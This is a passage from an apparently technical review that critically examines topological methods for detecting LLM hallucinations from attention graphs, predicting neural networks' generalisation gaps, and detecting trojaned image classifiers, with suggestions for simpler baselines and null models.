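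The main experiments used 100 labelled answers, and 50 worked nearly as well. Bazarova and colleagues call the method training-free because it fits no weights, but the choice of heads depends on labels. With so many heads and so few labels, some heads will look useful by chance. The best evidence that the chosen heads are not just lucky picks is that the same four in Mistral-7B, and the same three in Llama-2-7B, separated hallucinated answers from the others well on three datasets.

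Many of the selected heads are copying heads, which attend to whatever followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. Averaging the four strongest copying heads requires no hallucination labels. For Llama-2-7B, this gave AUCs of 89% on CoQA, a set of conversational questions about a passage, and 62% on MS MARCO, which has longer answers. For Mistral-7B, the figures were 77% and 66%.

When a copying head has nothing to copy, it tends to attend to the first token of the prompt, and Bazarova and colleagues often saw this pattern in hallucinated answers. The pattern is a puzzling explanation for a high score, because the first token belongs to the prompt, so strong attention to it shortens the forest and should make an answer look grounded. The score can rise only if this attention is weaker than the attention from grounded answers to the text they copy.

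### TOHA's results

Bazarova and colleagues tested TOHA on five models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. For all five, they used CoQA and SQuAD, which ask questions about a passage, and the news summaries in XSum. For three of the models, they also used MS MARCO and the news summaries in CNN/DM. TOHA's AUC ranged from 56% to 96%.

The main comparisons were with methods that use the model's output. Token entropy measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, and the version here takes the maximum over the answer's tokens. Semantic entropy samples several answers, groups them by meaning and measures how evenly they are spread over the groups. SelfCheckGPT tests whether other sampled answers support the original. The table averages the published AUCs over models and datasets.

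| Method | Extra answers | CoQA and SQuAD | MS MARCO, CNN/DM and XSum |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOHA | 0 | 86.9% | 64.9% |
| Maximum token entropy | 0 | 70.4% | 61.6% |
| Semantic entropy | 20 | 74.0% | 56.8% |
| SelfCheckGPT | 20 | 81.9% | 64.8% |

TOHA has a large advantage only on CoQA and SQuAD, and the labelling may explain part of it. There, the researchers labelled an answer as grounded only if it matched a reference answer exactly, and as hallucinated if it had little overlap with the references and GPT-4o confirmed the error. They left answers in between unlabelled. SQuAD's reference answers are phrases from the passage, so the grounded answers are largely copied text, which copying heads are well suited to detect. Counting how many of the answer's words appear in the passage would be a useful baseline.

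On the other three datasets, TOHA is about three points better than token entropy and equal to SelfCheckGPT. It runs about seven times faster than SelfCheckGPT, even when SelfCheckGPT samples only one extra answer.

A linear probe is a fairer comparison for TOHA than the methods in the table because, like TOHA, it uses labels. Bazarova and colleagues trained one on 100 labelled answers from LLaMA-2-13B. TOHA did better than the probe on CoQA (92% versus 65%), SQuAD (88% versus 78%), XSum (66% versus 58%) and MS MARCO (67% versus 62%), and the two were almost equal on CNN/DM (56% versus 55%).

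To test transfer across datasets, they chose Mistral-7B's heads on one dataset and measured the AUC on another. On CNN/DM and XSum, using heads from a different dataset made no statistically significant difference. With only five runs per setting, this does not show that performance is equal, and the AUC on CNN/DM was 60%, so it had little room to fall before reaching the chance level of 50%. But the result fits the finding that the same heads recur.

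### HalluZig and zigzag persistence

TOHA treats each head separately and does not follow changes between layers. Samaga, Gonzalez Arroyo and Dey (2026), in *HalluZig*, study those changes. Ordinary persistent homology cannot do this directly, because it requires a sequence of graphs that only gain edges, whereas an attention graph both gains and loses edges from one layer to the next. Zigzag persistence allows both. Between the graphs of two consecutive layers, it inserts a graph with all the edges of both:

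G₁ ⊆ G₁ ∪ G₂ ⊇ G₂ ⊆ G₂ ∪ G₃ ⊇ G₃ …

Each bar records the stretch of this sequence over which a component or loop survives.

For example, suppose that in layer 1, four tokens form a ring with edges 1–2, 2–3, 3–4 and 4–1. In layer 2, the edge 4–1 disappears and 1–3 appears, so tokens 1, 2 and 3 now form a ring. Each layer has one loop, so Betti numbers alone would show no change. The combined graph has two loops. One comes from layer 1 and ends in the combined graph, and the other begins in the combined graph and continues into layer 2. Zigzag persistence therefore shows that one loop replaced another.

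HalluZig works as follows:

1. Average the attention weights over all heads in each layer.
2. Keep the largest 10% of the weights as edges.
3. Compute the zigzag bars for loops, and discard those lasting fewer than five layers.
4. Convert the bars to a list of numbers. The best version is usually a persistence image, a 32 × 32 heat map of births and deaths.
5. Train a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, on these numbers.

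Averaging the heads keeps the computation manageable, but Samaga and colleagues acknowledge that it may dilute signals found in only a few heads, like those on which TOHA depends.

FAVA consists of passages that people have checked for errors, and TruthfulQA and NQ-Open contain general knowledge questions. The baselines include a score based on each token's attention to itself and the spectral features proposed in *Hallucination Detection in LLMs Using Spectral Features of Attention Maps* (2025). The main results give the best of several random seeds, and the appendix gives means over five seeds.

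| Data | Model | HalluZig, best seed | HalluZig, mean | Best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAVA | Llama-2-7B | 82.1% | 78.7% | 72.3% |
| FAVA | Llama-3-8B | 82.6% | 78.9% | 68.2% |
| FAVA | Vicuna-7B | 83.3% | 79.2% | 71.7% |
| TruthfulQA | Llama-3.1-8B | 73.3% | 65.9% | 58.9% |
| TruthfulQA | Llama-3.2-3B | 64.1% | 62.1% | 58.1% |
| NQ-Open | Llama-3.1-8B | 73.0% | 68.3% | 74.8% |
| NQ-Open | Llama-3.2-3B | 71.2% | 67.3% | 69.4% |

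On average, HalluZig does better than the baseline on FAVA and TruthfulQA but worse on NQ-Open. The FAVA baseline is a fixed formula, whereas HalluZig is trained on labelled passages. On a fourth dataset, summaries from RAGTruth, HalluZig's AUCs were 73% to 74%, compared with 54% to 60% for the same formula.

Text length could account for some of HalluZig's performance. In a graph with no filled triangles, the number of loops is the number of edges minus the number of tokens plus the number of components. Since HalluZig keeps a fixed share of the weights, the number of edges depends only on the number of tokens. With 100 tokens there are 4,950 pairs, so keeping 10% gives 495 edges and, if the graph is connected, 396 loops. A connected graph with 200 tokens has 1,791 loops. Discarding short bars changes these totals but does not remove the effect of length. Length probably isn't the whole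 explanation, because persistence entropy also tends to rise with the number of bars, yet it did little better than chance on RAGTruth. A classifier trained only on length would show how much of the performance length can explain.

Samaga and colleagues tested transfer between models but did not test it between datasets. A classifier trained on Vicuna-7B's attention beat the fixed formula by 3% on Llama-3-8B, and one trained on Llama-3-8B's attention beat it by 7% on Vicuna-7B. Both models read passages from FAVA, so a classifier that relied on a property of the text, such as its length, would also transfer.

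They also found that the first 70% of the layers gave over 98% of the full model's F1 score, which is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. They infer that hallucinations form in the middle layers. But a high F1 score is easy to get on this test set. The published rates imply about 92 test passages, of which 56 belong to the positive class. Calling every passage positive would give an F1 of 76%, which is more than 90% of the full model's score. AUC at each depth would be more informative. The method also needs the complete text, so it can detect a hallucination only after the model has written it.

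The same problem affects the evidence for zigzag persistence. Ordinary persistent homology, applied to each layer separately, had an F1 about 13% lower. It is a weak baseline, because labeling every passage positive gives a higher F1.

### Persistent homology of attention heads

Mason and Anand (2026), in *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, report a smaller test in which each point is an attention head instead of a token. For each response, they turned the attention weights of each head in the last 15 layers into one vector and computed a Vietoris–Rips diagram from these vectors. The table shows the total lifetimes of components and loops, averaged over four kinds of question.

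| Kind of question | Components | Loops |
|---|---|---|
| Common facts | 2.3 | 4.7 |
| True but surprising facts | 2.8 | 4.2 |
| Plausible fabrications | 8.1 | 1.2 |
| Obvious fabrications | 12.4 | 0.3 |

The differences are large, but Mason and Anand give no AUC or measure of variation, and they say their main conclusions do not depend on this test. A higher total for components means the heads' attention patterns are further apart. Longer responses would also raise the total, because each vector has more entries. Length would not explain the fall in loop lifetimes, since it should raise those too.

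Mason and Anand's main detector is average token entropy, which distinguished answerable from unanswerable questions with an AUC of 75.7%. Response length alone reached 63%. They did not measure how well the topological totals perform on the same task, and they give conflicting accounts of whether fabrications have higher or lower entropy.

### Topology or access to attention weights

To find out what topology contributes, one has to give the same classifier different summaries of the same attention weights. Binkowski, Adamczewski and Kajdanowicz (2026) do this in *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*. They used four models and seven datasets of questions and mathematical problems, and trained a logistic regression on each summary, using every head. These are the average AUCs over the 28 combinations:

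| Summary of attention | Average AUC |
|---|---|
| Attention of each token to itself | 79.4% |
| Laplacian eigenvalues | 80.5% |
| Share of attention on the response rather than the prompt | 81.2% |
| TOHA's forest length | 81.2% |
| Largest amounts of attention that tokens receive | 82.4% |

The forest length does no better on average than a simple ratio. Most of these datasets provide no passage for the answer to rely on, which puts TOHA's score at a disadvantage. But the two measures were also almost equal on SQuADv2, which does provide a passage: 77.5% for the forest length and 77.3% for the ratio.

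Training matters more than the choice of summary. A fixed formula based on each token's attention to itself averaged 70.0%, about nine points below the classifier trained on the same kind of information. Most of the performance in this comparison comes from access to the attention weights and from labels that show which heads to use.

Bazarova and colleagues found a clearer advantage for the forest when they used a small labelled set to select only a few heads. With Llama-2-7B, the forest's AUC was 90% on CoQA and 68% on XSum, compared with 76% and 59% for the ratio. The forest may therefore be a better summary when labels are scarce, even if a classifier trained on every head can perform as well with the ratio.

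The spectral features are also simple. The Laplacian is a matrix built from a graph's weights and total connections, and its eigenvalues can reveal bottlenecks. But tokens attend only to themselves and earlier tokens, so the matrix is triangular and its eigenvalues are its diagonal entries. Binkowski and colleagues show that each is the average attention a token receives minus its attention to itself.

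Jalilifard, Rocha and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Hallucination in LLMs*, report an average AUC about three points higher than that of the Laplacian eigenvalues, across four models and two datasets. Their features are the entropy of the attention weights and percentiles of a quantity called outgoingness, though they describe these as topological. An edge's outgoingness adds up the attention that each of its two tokens gives to tokens other than itself. Since a token's weights add up to 1, each term is one minus the token's attention to itself. In Phi-4 and Qwen3-32B, hallucinated answers had more self-attention in most heads, while in Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B the pattern was reversed. A detector based on self-attention would therefore need labelled examples from each model to determine whether more or less self-attention indicates a hallucination.

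The pattern of connections may still contain information that these summaries leave out. In *Neural Message-Passing on Attention Graphs for Hallucination Detection*, Frasca, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2025) attached activations to the tokens in attention graphs and trained a graph neural network, which passes information along the edges, on the result. They prove that the network can reproduce earlier attention-based scores, and it consistently outperformed other leading methods in their tests. They attribute these results to both the graph structure and the combination of attention with activations. The network learns which connections matter without computing homology.

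## Predicting generalisation, and testing whether a simpler statistic does as well

The attention graphs in the previous section have tokens as nodes and describe one answer at a time. Other researchers build graphs whose nodes are the network's units, and use them to estimate how accurate the whole network will be on new data. They usually estimate the generalisation gap, which is training accuracy minus test accuracy. A network that is right on 99% of its training images and 85% of new ones has a gap of 14 points. If researchers could estimate the gap from training data alone, they would not need to collect a test set, and could not accidentally tune a network to it.

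### The neuron graph

To build a neuron graph, a researcher runs many inputs through the network and records every unit's activation for each. The distance between units i and j is

dᵢⱼ = 1 − |corr(i, j)|,

where corr is the ordinary correlation over inputs. Units that always rise and fall together are at distance 0, as are units that move in exactly opposite ways. Unrelated units are at distance 1.

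As an example, take the small classifier from the first section, with the four corners of the unit square as inputs. Hidden unit h₁ is active only for (1, 0) and h₂ only for (0, 1), so their correlation is −1/3 and their distance is 0.67. The score for class A, h₁ + h₂, has a correlation of 0.58 with each hidden unit, so its distance from each is 0.42. The score for class B is constant, so its correlations are undefined and it is left out. The three remaining units form one component at scale 0.42. The distances depend on the inputs as well as the network. If the only inputs are (1, 0) and (0, 1), the hidden units have a correlation of −1 and a distance of 0.

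A loop in this graph is a ring of units in which neighbours correlate more strongly than units on opposite sides. If four units have correlations of 0.6 with their neighbours and 0.3 across the ring, the loop appears at 0.4 and disappears at 0.7.

### Estimating the gap from life and midlife

Corneanu, Madadi and colleagues (2020), in *Computing the Testing Error without a Testing Set*, treated each filter of a convolutional network as one unit and used its mean output as the activation. They computed H1 and reduced the diagram to two averages over its C loops:

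life λ = (1/C) Σ (d − b) and midlife μ = (1/C) Σ (b + d)/2.

The estimated gap is c₁λ + c₂μ + c₃, with the constants fitted to networks whose test accuracy is known. The method therefore needs test sets for those networks but not for the new one.

They trained six architectures, from a network with two convolutional layers to VGG16 and ResNet-18, on four image collections. They also tested the method on recognising facial muscle movements and on labelling every pixel of a scene. Life had an average correlation of −0.76 with the gap, and midlife had one of 0.82. Networks overfitted less when their loops lived longer and more when their loops appeared at larger scales.

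The estimates missed the true test performance by an average of 8.45 points for object recognition, 5.52 for facial movements and 4.60 for scenes. Corneanu and colleagues say this is as accurate as using a labelled test set, but a very small test set would be just as accurate. If a network's true accuracy is 70%, its measured accuracy on 19 random images is off by about 8.5 points on average.

The regression's errors also grew when it was tested on an unfamiliar data set. For the four architectures tested both ways, leaving out one trained network gave an average error of 7.2 points, and leaving out a whole data set gave 10.5. The worst case was 22.5 points, for the four-layer network on CIFAR-100.

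Some of the success may come from how the networks varied. To get a range of generalisation gaps, the researchers trained networks on 30%, 50% or 100% of the available data, and networks trained on less data usually have larger gaps. A regression on the number of training images might therefore predict much of the variation in the gap. The researchers do not report this comparison, or the error from always guessing the average gap.

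### A wider test on contest networks

*Predicting the generalization gap in neural networks using topological data analysis* (Ballester, Arnal Clemente and colleagues, 2022) tested the idea on networks from a 2020 contest on predicting generalisation. It used 96 VGG-like networks trained on CIFAR-10 and 54 network-in-network models trained on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers.

These networks have too many units for a full computation of H1, so the researchers took samples:

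1. Choose 2,000 training images at random.
2. Count how often each unit has the largest activation in the whole network.
3. Draw 3,000 units, giving those with a count above zero a probability proportional to it. All the others share a total probability of 1/2,001.
4. Compute H0 and H1 for the sampled units.
5. Repeat the draw 20 times and combine the summaries.

At most 2,000 units can come first, so at least 1,000 of the 3,000 sampled must be units that never do. In practice the sample contains nearly all the units that ever come first, plus a random selection of the rest. This rule, unlike correlation, depends on the scale of each ReLU unit, which can change without affecting the network's outputs.

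They then fitted linear regressions to half the networks and tested them on the other half. The score is R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average gap, and negative for worse ones. The table compares the best topological model for each group with the three winning entries in the contest.

| Predictor | Basis | R², CIFAR-10 networks | R², SVHN networks |
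|---|---|---|---|
| Topological | Births and deaths in the neuron graph | 0.56 | 0.93 |
| Interpex | How well each layer's activations form clusters | −0.05 | 0.95 |
| Always Generalize | Accuracy on altered images | 0.97 | 0.89 |
| BrAIn | A graph built from internal activations | 0.45 | 0.72 |

The topological predictor came second in both groups. On the CIFAR-10 networks, it scored far below a method that only measures how well the network handles altered images. On the SVHN networks, its score did not differ significantly from Interpex's. The comparison slightly favours the topological predictor, because Ballester and colleagues tried 11 sets of summaries with three choices of homology dimension and reported the best of the 33 combinations for each group. Each competing method had only one measure.

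Depth could explain much of the high score on SVHN. Those networks had 6, 9 or 12 convolutional layers, and they clustered by depth in plots of the topological summaries against the generalisation gap. The researchers acknowledge that depth strongly influences the gap. They did not include depth as a predictor in the published comparison, although counting layers requires no activations.

Among networks of equal depth, a higher average death and a smaller spread of deaths went with a smaller generalisation gap. This is better evidence for the method, though the researchers show it only in plots. They suggest that weaker correlations mean the units have learned a wider variety of features.

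This pattern is hard to reconcile with the 2020 study, where loops at larger scales went with a larger generalisation gap. The cause may be that study's formula, which uses the correlation itself as the distance, although the text describes strongly correlated units as connected. If the software followed the formula, large scales meant strong correlations, and both studies found that networks with weakly correlated units generalise better. If it followed the text, the two studies found roughly opposite patterns.

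### Detecting trojaned networks

The same kind of graph has also been used to study trojan attacks, in which someone adds training images that carry a small trigger pattern and a wrong label. The trained network behaves normally except on images that contain the trigger. In *Topological Detection of Trojaned Neural Networks*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2021) compared 70 clean and 70 trojaned ResNet-18s trained on MNIST. The trojaned networks had a lower average H0 death, meaning their units were more strongly correlated, and their longest-lived loop lasted longer. This loop often included an edge between an early layer and a late one, which the researchers interpret as a shortcut from units that detect the trigger to units that determine the answer.

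A detector based on this finding needs only a few clean images, which it alters pixel by pixel to get enough inputs. A small neural network then classifies each suspect network from 12 topological features. The detector's AUC was between 89% and 97% on four groups of networks. On networks from a public contest, it was 87% for ResNets and 69% for DenseNets.

For ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10, a classifier using the persistence diagram detected trojaned networks with an AUC of 97%, compared with 81% for one given the whole correlation matrix. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the shortcut is not directly visible in the matrix. But the diagram is computed from the matrix, so it cannot contain more information, and 120 networks were too few to learn which of the matrix's many entries matter. If the shortcut distinguishes trojaned networks, the strongest correlation between an early unit and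 a late one should be a good predictor by itself.

### The persistent-homology dimension of activations

Another predictor returns to clouds in which each point is an input. The length L of a minimum spanning tree, which is the sum of the finite H0 lifetimes, grows as more points are sampled from a shape. For a shape of dimension D, it grows in proportion to n^((D − 1)/D). If m is the slope of log L against log n, the persistent-homology dimension is therefore

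D = 1 / (1 − m).

If quadrupling the number of points doubles the length of the tree, m is 0.5 and D is 2. This version uses only the tree, not holes, despite its name.

Magai checked the estimate on artificial images with a known upper limit on their dimension. The estimate was 9.0 for a limit of 8, but only 46.6 for a limit of 96. Three standard estimators gave even lower values for the limit of 96, between 14 and 36.

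In Magai's experiments, the dimension of the training images' softmax outputs was related to test accuracy at different stages of training. The correlation between test accuracy and the total H0 lifetime in the last hidden layer was −0.92 for a ResNet and −0.965 for its variant SE-ResNet. *Topology and geometry of data manifold in deep learning* (2022) gives a correlation of −0.87 between test accuracy and a summary of H1.

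Correlations over the course of training are weak evidence, because almost anything that changes steadily during training, including the training loss, will correlate with accuracy. *Persistent Homology Captures the Generalization of Neural Networks Without A Validation Set* (Gutiérrez-Fandiño, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues, 2021) reports a correlation of this kind, between validation accuracy and the distance between a network's persistence diagrams at successive stages of training. The weights usually change less as accuracy levels off, and that alone would shrink the distance.

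Magai also attributes the fall in dimension to each class collapsing to a single point, which would bring the dimension to 0. The formula above would instead give an estimate of 1, because m is 0 once extra points no longer lengthen the tree.

Comparing finished networks is a better test. Total H0 lifetime had a correlation of −0.9 among 50 ResNets with at least 95% training accuracy, and −0.867 among 16 vision transformers. The correlation is with the generalisation gap according to the text, but with test accuracy according to the captions. A negative correlation fits the paper's argument that networks with the simplest final representations generalise best only if it is with test accuracy. The ResNets had three different depths and again clustered by architecture, so depth needs to be ruled out as an explanation here too.

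### Neural persistence and the variance of the weights

The neural persistence score of Rieck and colleagues uses only the network's weights. To compare networks of different sizes, they divide each layer's score by its largest possible value, √(n − 1) for n units, and average over the layers. The score is high when a few weights are much larger than the rest, because the maximum spanning tree must then include many weak connections.

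In a test on MNIST, the score clearly separated successfully trained single-layer networks from random weight matrices, while networks whose training had failed resembled random Gaussian matrices. Rieck and colleagues proposed stopping training when the score stops growing. They report accuracy comparable to stopping by validation loss, with less training.

Girrbach and Christensen identified two properties of the weights that affect the score, their variance and how the large ones are arranged. Suppose three units send signals to three others, and four of the nine connections have strength 1 and five have strength 0.1. If the four strong connections form a chain, the tree includes all of them and one weak one, and the layer's neural persistence before normalisation is 0.9. If they link two senders to the same two receivers, they form a ring, so the tree can include only three of them and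 needs two weak connections. The score then rises to 1.27, although the weights and their variance are the same.

Shuffling the weights within a layer destroys any such arrangement but does not change their variance. Girrbach and Christensen applied this test to networks with two to four layers of weights, trained on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and EMNIST. They trained 20 networks for every combination of data set, depth, width and activation function, and compared the scores before and after shuffling.

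| Layer | Comparisons | Significant differences |
|---|---|---|
| First | 72 | 60 |
| Later | 144 | 0 |

In the later layers, shuffling the weights mostly changed the score by less than 0.02, about as much as starting from different random weights did. The arrangement of the large weights therefore has no detectable effect on the score there. In the first layer and in single-layer networks, the arrangement does matter, probably because some pixels are more useful than others.

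With the arrangement of the weights ruled out, their variance was the remaining possible explanation for differences in neural persistence. The logarithm of the variance explained about 99% of these differences in single-layer networks trained on the same data. The relationship was also roughly linear in deep networks. Neural persistence is higher when the variance is lower, because most weights are then small compared with the largest weight in the network.

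Variance also worked as well as neural persistence for deciding when to stop training. With variance, training lasted two epochs (passes through the training data) longer on average, and test accuracy was slightly higher. Variance was also about as good at distinguishing networks trained with techniques such as dropout.

### Deep graph persistence

Girrbach and Christensen tried to repair the measure. Their deep graph persistence considers paths through the whole network instead of treating each layer separately:

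1. In each layer, subtract the mean weight and divide by the standard deviation.
2. Take absolute values and divide by the largest in the network.
3. Define the strength of a path from an input to an output as its weakest connection.
4. For every input and output, find the strongest path between them.
5. Compute neural persistence from the table of these strengths.

If one path has connections of 0.9 and 0.3 and another has 0.6 and 0.5, the table entry is 0.5.

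The new score no longer follows the variance of the weights, but it is no better for deciding when to stop training. The researchers conclude that judging generalisation from weights alone remains difficult.

They had more success with a version that multiplies each weight by the incoming activation, as the topological uncertainty score of Lacombe and colleagues does, and used it to detect whether a batch of images had been corrupted. The table shows how often each method detected corruption in batches of 100 MNIST images. "Standardised" methods include the first step above.

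| Method | Gaussian noise | Uniform noise | Blur | Missing pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax outputs | 65% | 48% | 7% | 67% |
| Topological uncertainty | 37% | 21% | 12% | 62% |
| Topological uncertainty, standardised | 75% | 58% | 18% | 58% |
| Deep graph persistence, not standardised | 68% | 50% | 11% | 56% |
| Deep graph persistence, standardised | 79% | 65% | 20% | 58% |

Standardising the old score produces about 90% of the improvement on Gaussian noise and 84% on uniform noise, so most of the gain doesn't require following paths through the network. For missing pixels, the plain softmax outputs worked best. Deep graph persistence was also worse than the other methods at detecting rotated or enlarged images. The experiments covered only fully connected networks.

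### Simpler statistics on the same data

The shuffling experiment is a good template for testing any topological result. It keeps a simple statistic that the topological score might be tracking, destroys all other structure and checks whether the score changes. The right statistic to keep depends on what the topology is computed from.

| Topological result | Simpler statistic |
|---|---|
| Average or total H0 lifetime of activations | Average distance to the nearest neighbour; average distance between all pairs |
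| Classes merging into single components | Ratio of distances within classes to distances between them; k-means or average-linkage clusters |
| Persistent-homology dimension | Effective dimension from the covariance spectrum |
| Classifier trained on diagrams | Linear probe trained on the average activations of the same clouds |
| Neuron graph | Mean and spread of the correlations |
| Graph of weights | Variance of the weights |

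The covariance spectrum is the list of variances v₁, v₂, … along the principal components. One common definition of effective dimension is (Σv)² / Σv², which equals k if the variance is spread evenly over k directions and is close to 1 if nearly all of it lies in one.

The simpler statistic should get the same inputs, rescaling and number of labels as the topological one. Either high or low values of it should be allowed to predict the outcome, since reversed softmax confidence was a strong detector in some of the earlier tests. If both statistics predict the outcome equally well, there is no reason to prefer the topological one. If the topological one does better, the next step is to put both in one regression and test whether the topological term still improves predictions for new networks.

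### Null models

A null model estimates what the topological score would be if the structure were absent. A useful null model for a cloud of activations is a Gaussian cloud with the same number of points, mean and covariance. The researcher generates perhaps 200 such clouds, computes the same summary for each and checks whether the real value lies outside their range. Malhotra and colleagues used random points that matched only the number of points and the number of coordinates. The Gaussian cloud is a stricter test because a real layer's variance is usually concentrated in a few directions, which the Gaussian cloud reproduces.

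A cloud can fall outside the range without having holes. ReLU activations are never negative and are often exactly zero, so they are not Gaussian, and classes that form separate clusters also differ from a single Gaussian. A better null for loops is a separate Gaussian for each class, with that class's mean and covariance, because it reproduces the clusters. If the loops in the real cloud persist no longer than those in clouds drawn from this null, the positions and spreads of the classes are enough to explain them.

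A null of Gaussian activations with the same covariance cannot test a neuron graph. All the distances in the graph come from correlations, so the null produces the same graph, apart from sampling error. Any predictive information in the graph's diagram is already in the correlation matrix. The researcher can instead keep the covariance spectrum and randomise the directions of the principal components to test whether the pattern of correlations matters beyond their overall strength.

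Running the same inputs through a network with random initial weights shows how much of the topology comes from the data and the architecture rather than training. For the contest networks, one could compute the summaries before training and use them to predict the generalisation gap after training. A high R² would suggest that the summaries mainly identify the architecture, because the networks would not yet have learned anything when the summaries were computed.

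### Removing parts and changing settings

Leaving out H1 is the easiest ablation and takes the least compute, since H0 needs only a spanning tree. On the CIFAR-10 contest networks, the best model with both dimensions had an R² of 0.56, against 0.43 for the same summaries of H1 alone. On the SVHN networks, H1 alone scored 0.93 and adding H0 lowered this to 0.92. No model with only H0 was among the top three in either group, so H1 did contribute something here. But H1 also depends on weaker correlations than those in the spanning tree, and a few percentiles of all the correlations might supply the same information.

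The result should also hold when the scale, distance measure or sample changes. For example, a loop found with Euclidean distance in one set of 500 inputs should also appear at neighbouring scales, with another reasonable distance measure and in 500 new inputs. Finding no loop requires the same checks, because noise in many dimensions can hide a real one. Ideally, the researcher fixes the settings on one set of networks and reports the result on another.

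### Confounders and unfamiliar architectures

Tan, García-Redondo and colleagues (2024) carry out the most thorough test of this kind in *On the Limitations of Fractal Dimension as a Measure of Generalization*. They study the persistent-homology dimension of the path that a network's weights follow during 5,000 extra training steps after convergence. Earlier theory had linked a higher dimension to a larger generalisation gap.

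In seven-layer networks trained on MNIST, two simpler statistics correlated more strongly with the generalisation gap than dimension did. The rank correlation was 0.78 for dimension, −0.97 for the length of the final weight vector, and −0.98 for the learning rate divided by the batch size, which can be calculated without measuring the network.

The researchers then checked whether the learning rate was driving both the dimension and the gap. At each batch size, they removed the part of each quantity that was predictable from the learning rate and correlated what was left. For five-layer networks on MNIST, a significant correlation remained at only one of six batch sizes. A more general test of independence found no significant link in 11 of 12 cases on MNIST, but most cases on a data set of house prices still showed a link.

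Tan and colleagues also trained networks on random labels before the real ones, to make them generalise badly. The dimension should have been higher for these networks, and it was for AlexNet, but it was lower for a five-layer network on MNIST and a convolutional network on CIFAR-10. When they varied the width of a network instead, the dimension did not follow the generalisation gap.

The contest study needs the same test, with networks held out by depth instead of learning rate. Ballester and colleagues split the networks in half at random, so networks of every depth could appear in both the training and test halves. It would be much harder to fit the regression to the SVHN networks with 6 and 9 layers and predict the generalisation gap of those with 12, but that would be closer to how people would use the method. Corneanu and colleagues held out single networks and whole data sets in their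 tests, but never an architecture.

### Short bars also record geometry

A topological predictor that passes all these tests may still predict well for reasons other than holes. Among the contest networks, the list of the ten longest lifetimes, which should include any real holes, was one of the least successful summaries. The averages and standard deviations of all births and deaths did best. Ballester and colleagues conclude that the short-lived features near the diagonal matter, contrary to the usual view that they are noise.

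Such features can carry information about dimension, density and curvature. For example, four points at the corners of a square form a loop. If distances are measured along the surface on which the points lie, the loop on a flat surface disappears at 1.41 times the scale at which it appears. On a sphere, four evenly spaced points 45 degrees from the north pole are 60 degrees from their neighbours and 90 degrees from the opposite corner, so the ratio is 1.5. On a saddle-shaped surface, the ratio is less than 1.41. These patches have no holes, and the loop exists only because there are so few points, but the ratio still depends on the surface's curvature.

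With thousands of points there are many such loops, and their average lifetime can measure curvature fairly precisely. If curvature affects how well a network generalises, H1 will predict the generalisation gap even if no activation space has a real hole. To test whether large holes explain the prediction, one could fit one model to the few longest bars and another to the rest. If the second model still predicts the gap, the prediction does not depend on large holes, and the natural next step is to compare it with predictions from direct estimates of dimension, density and curvature.
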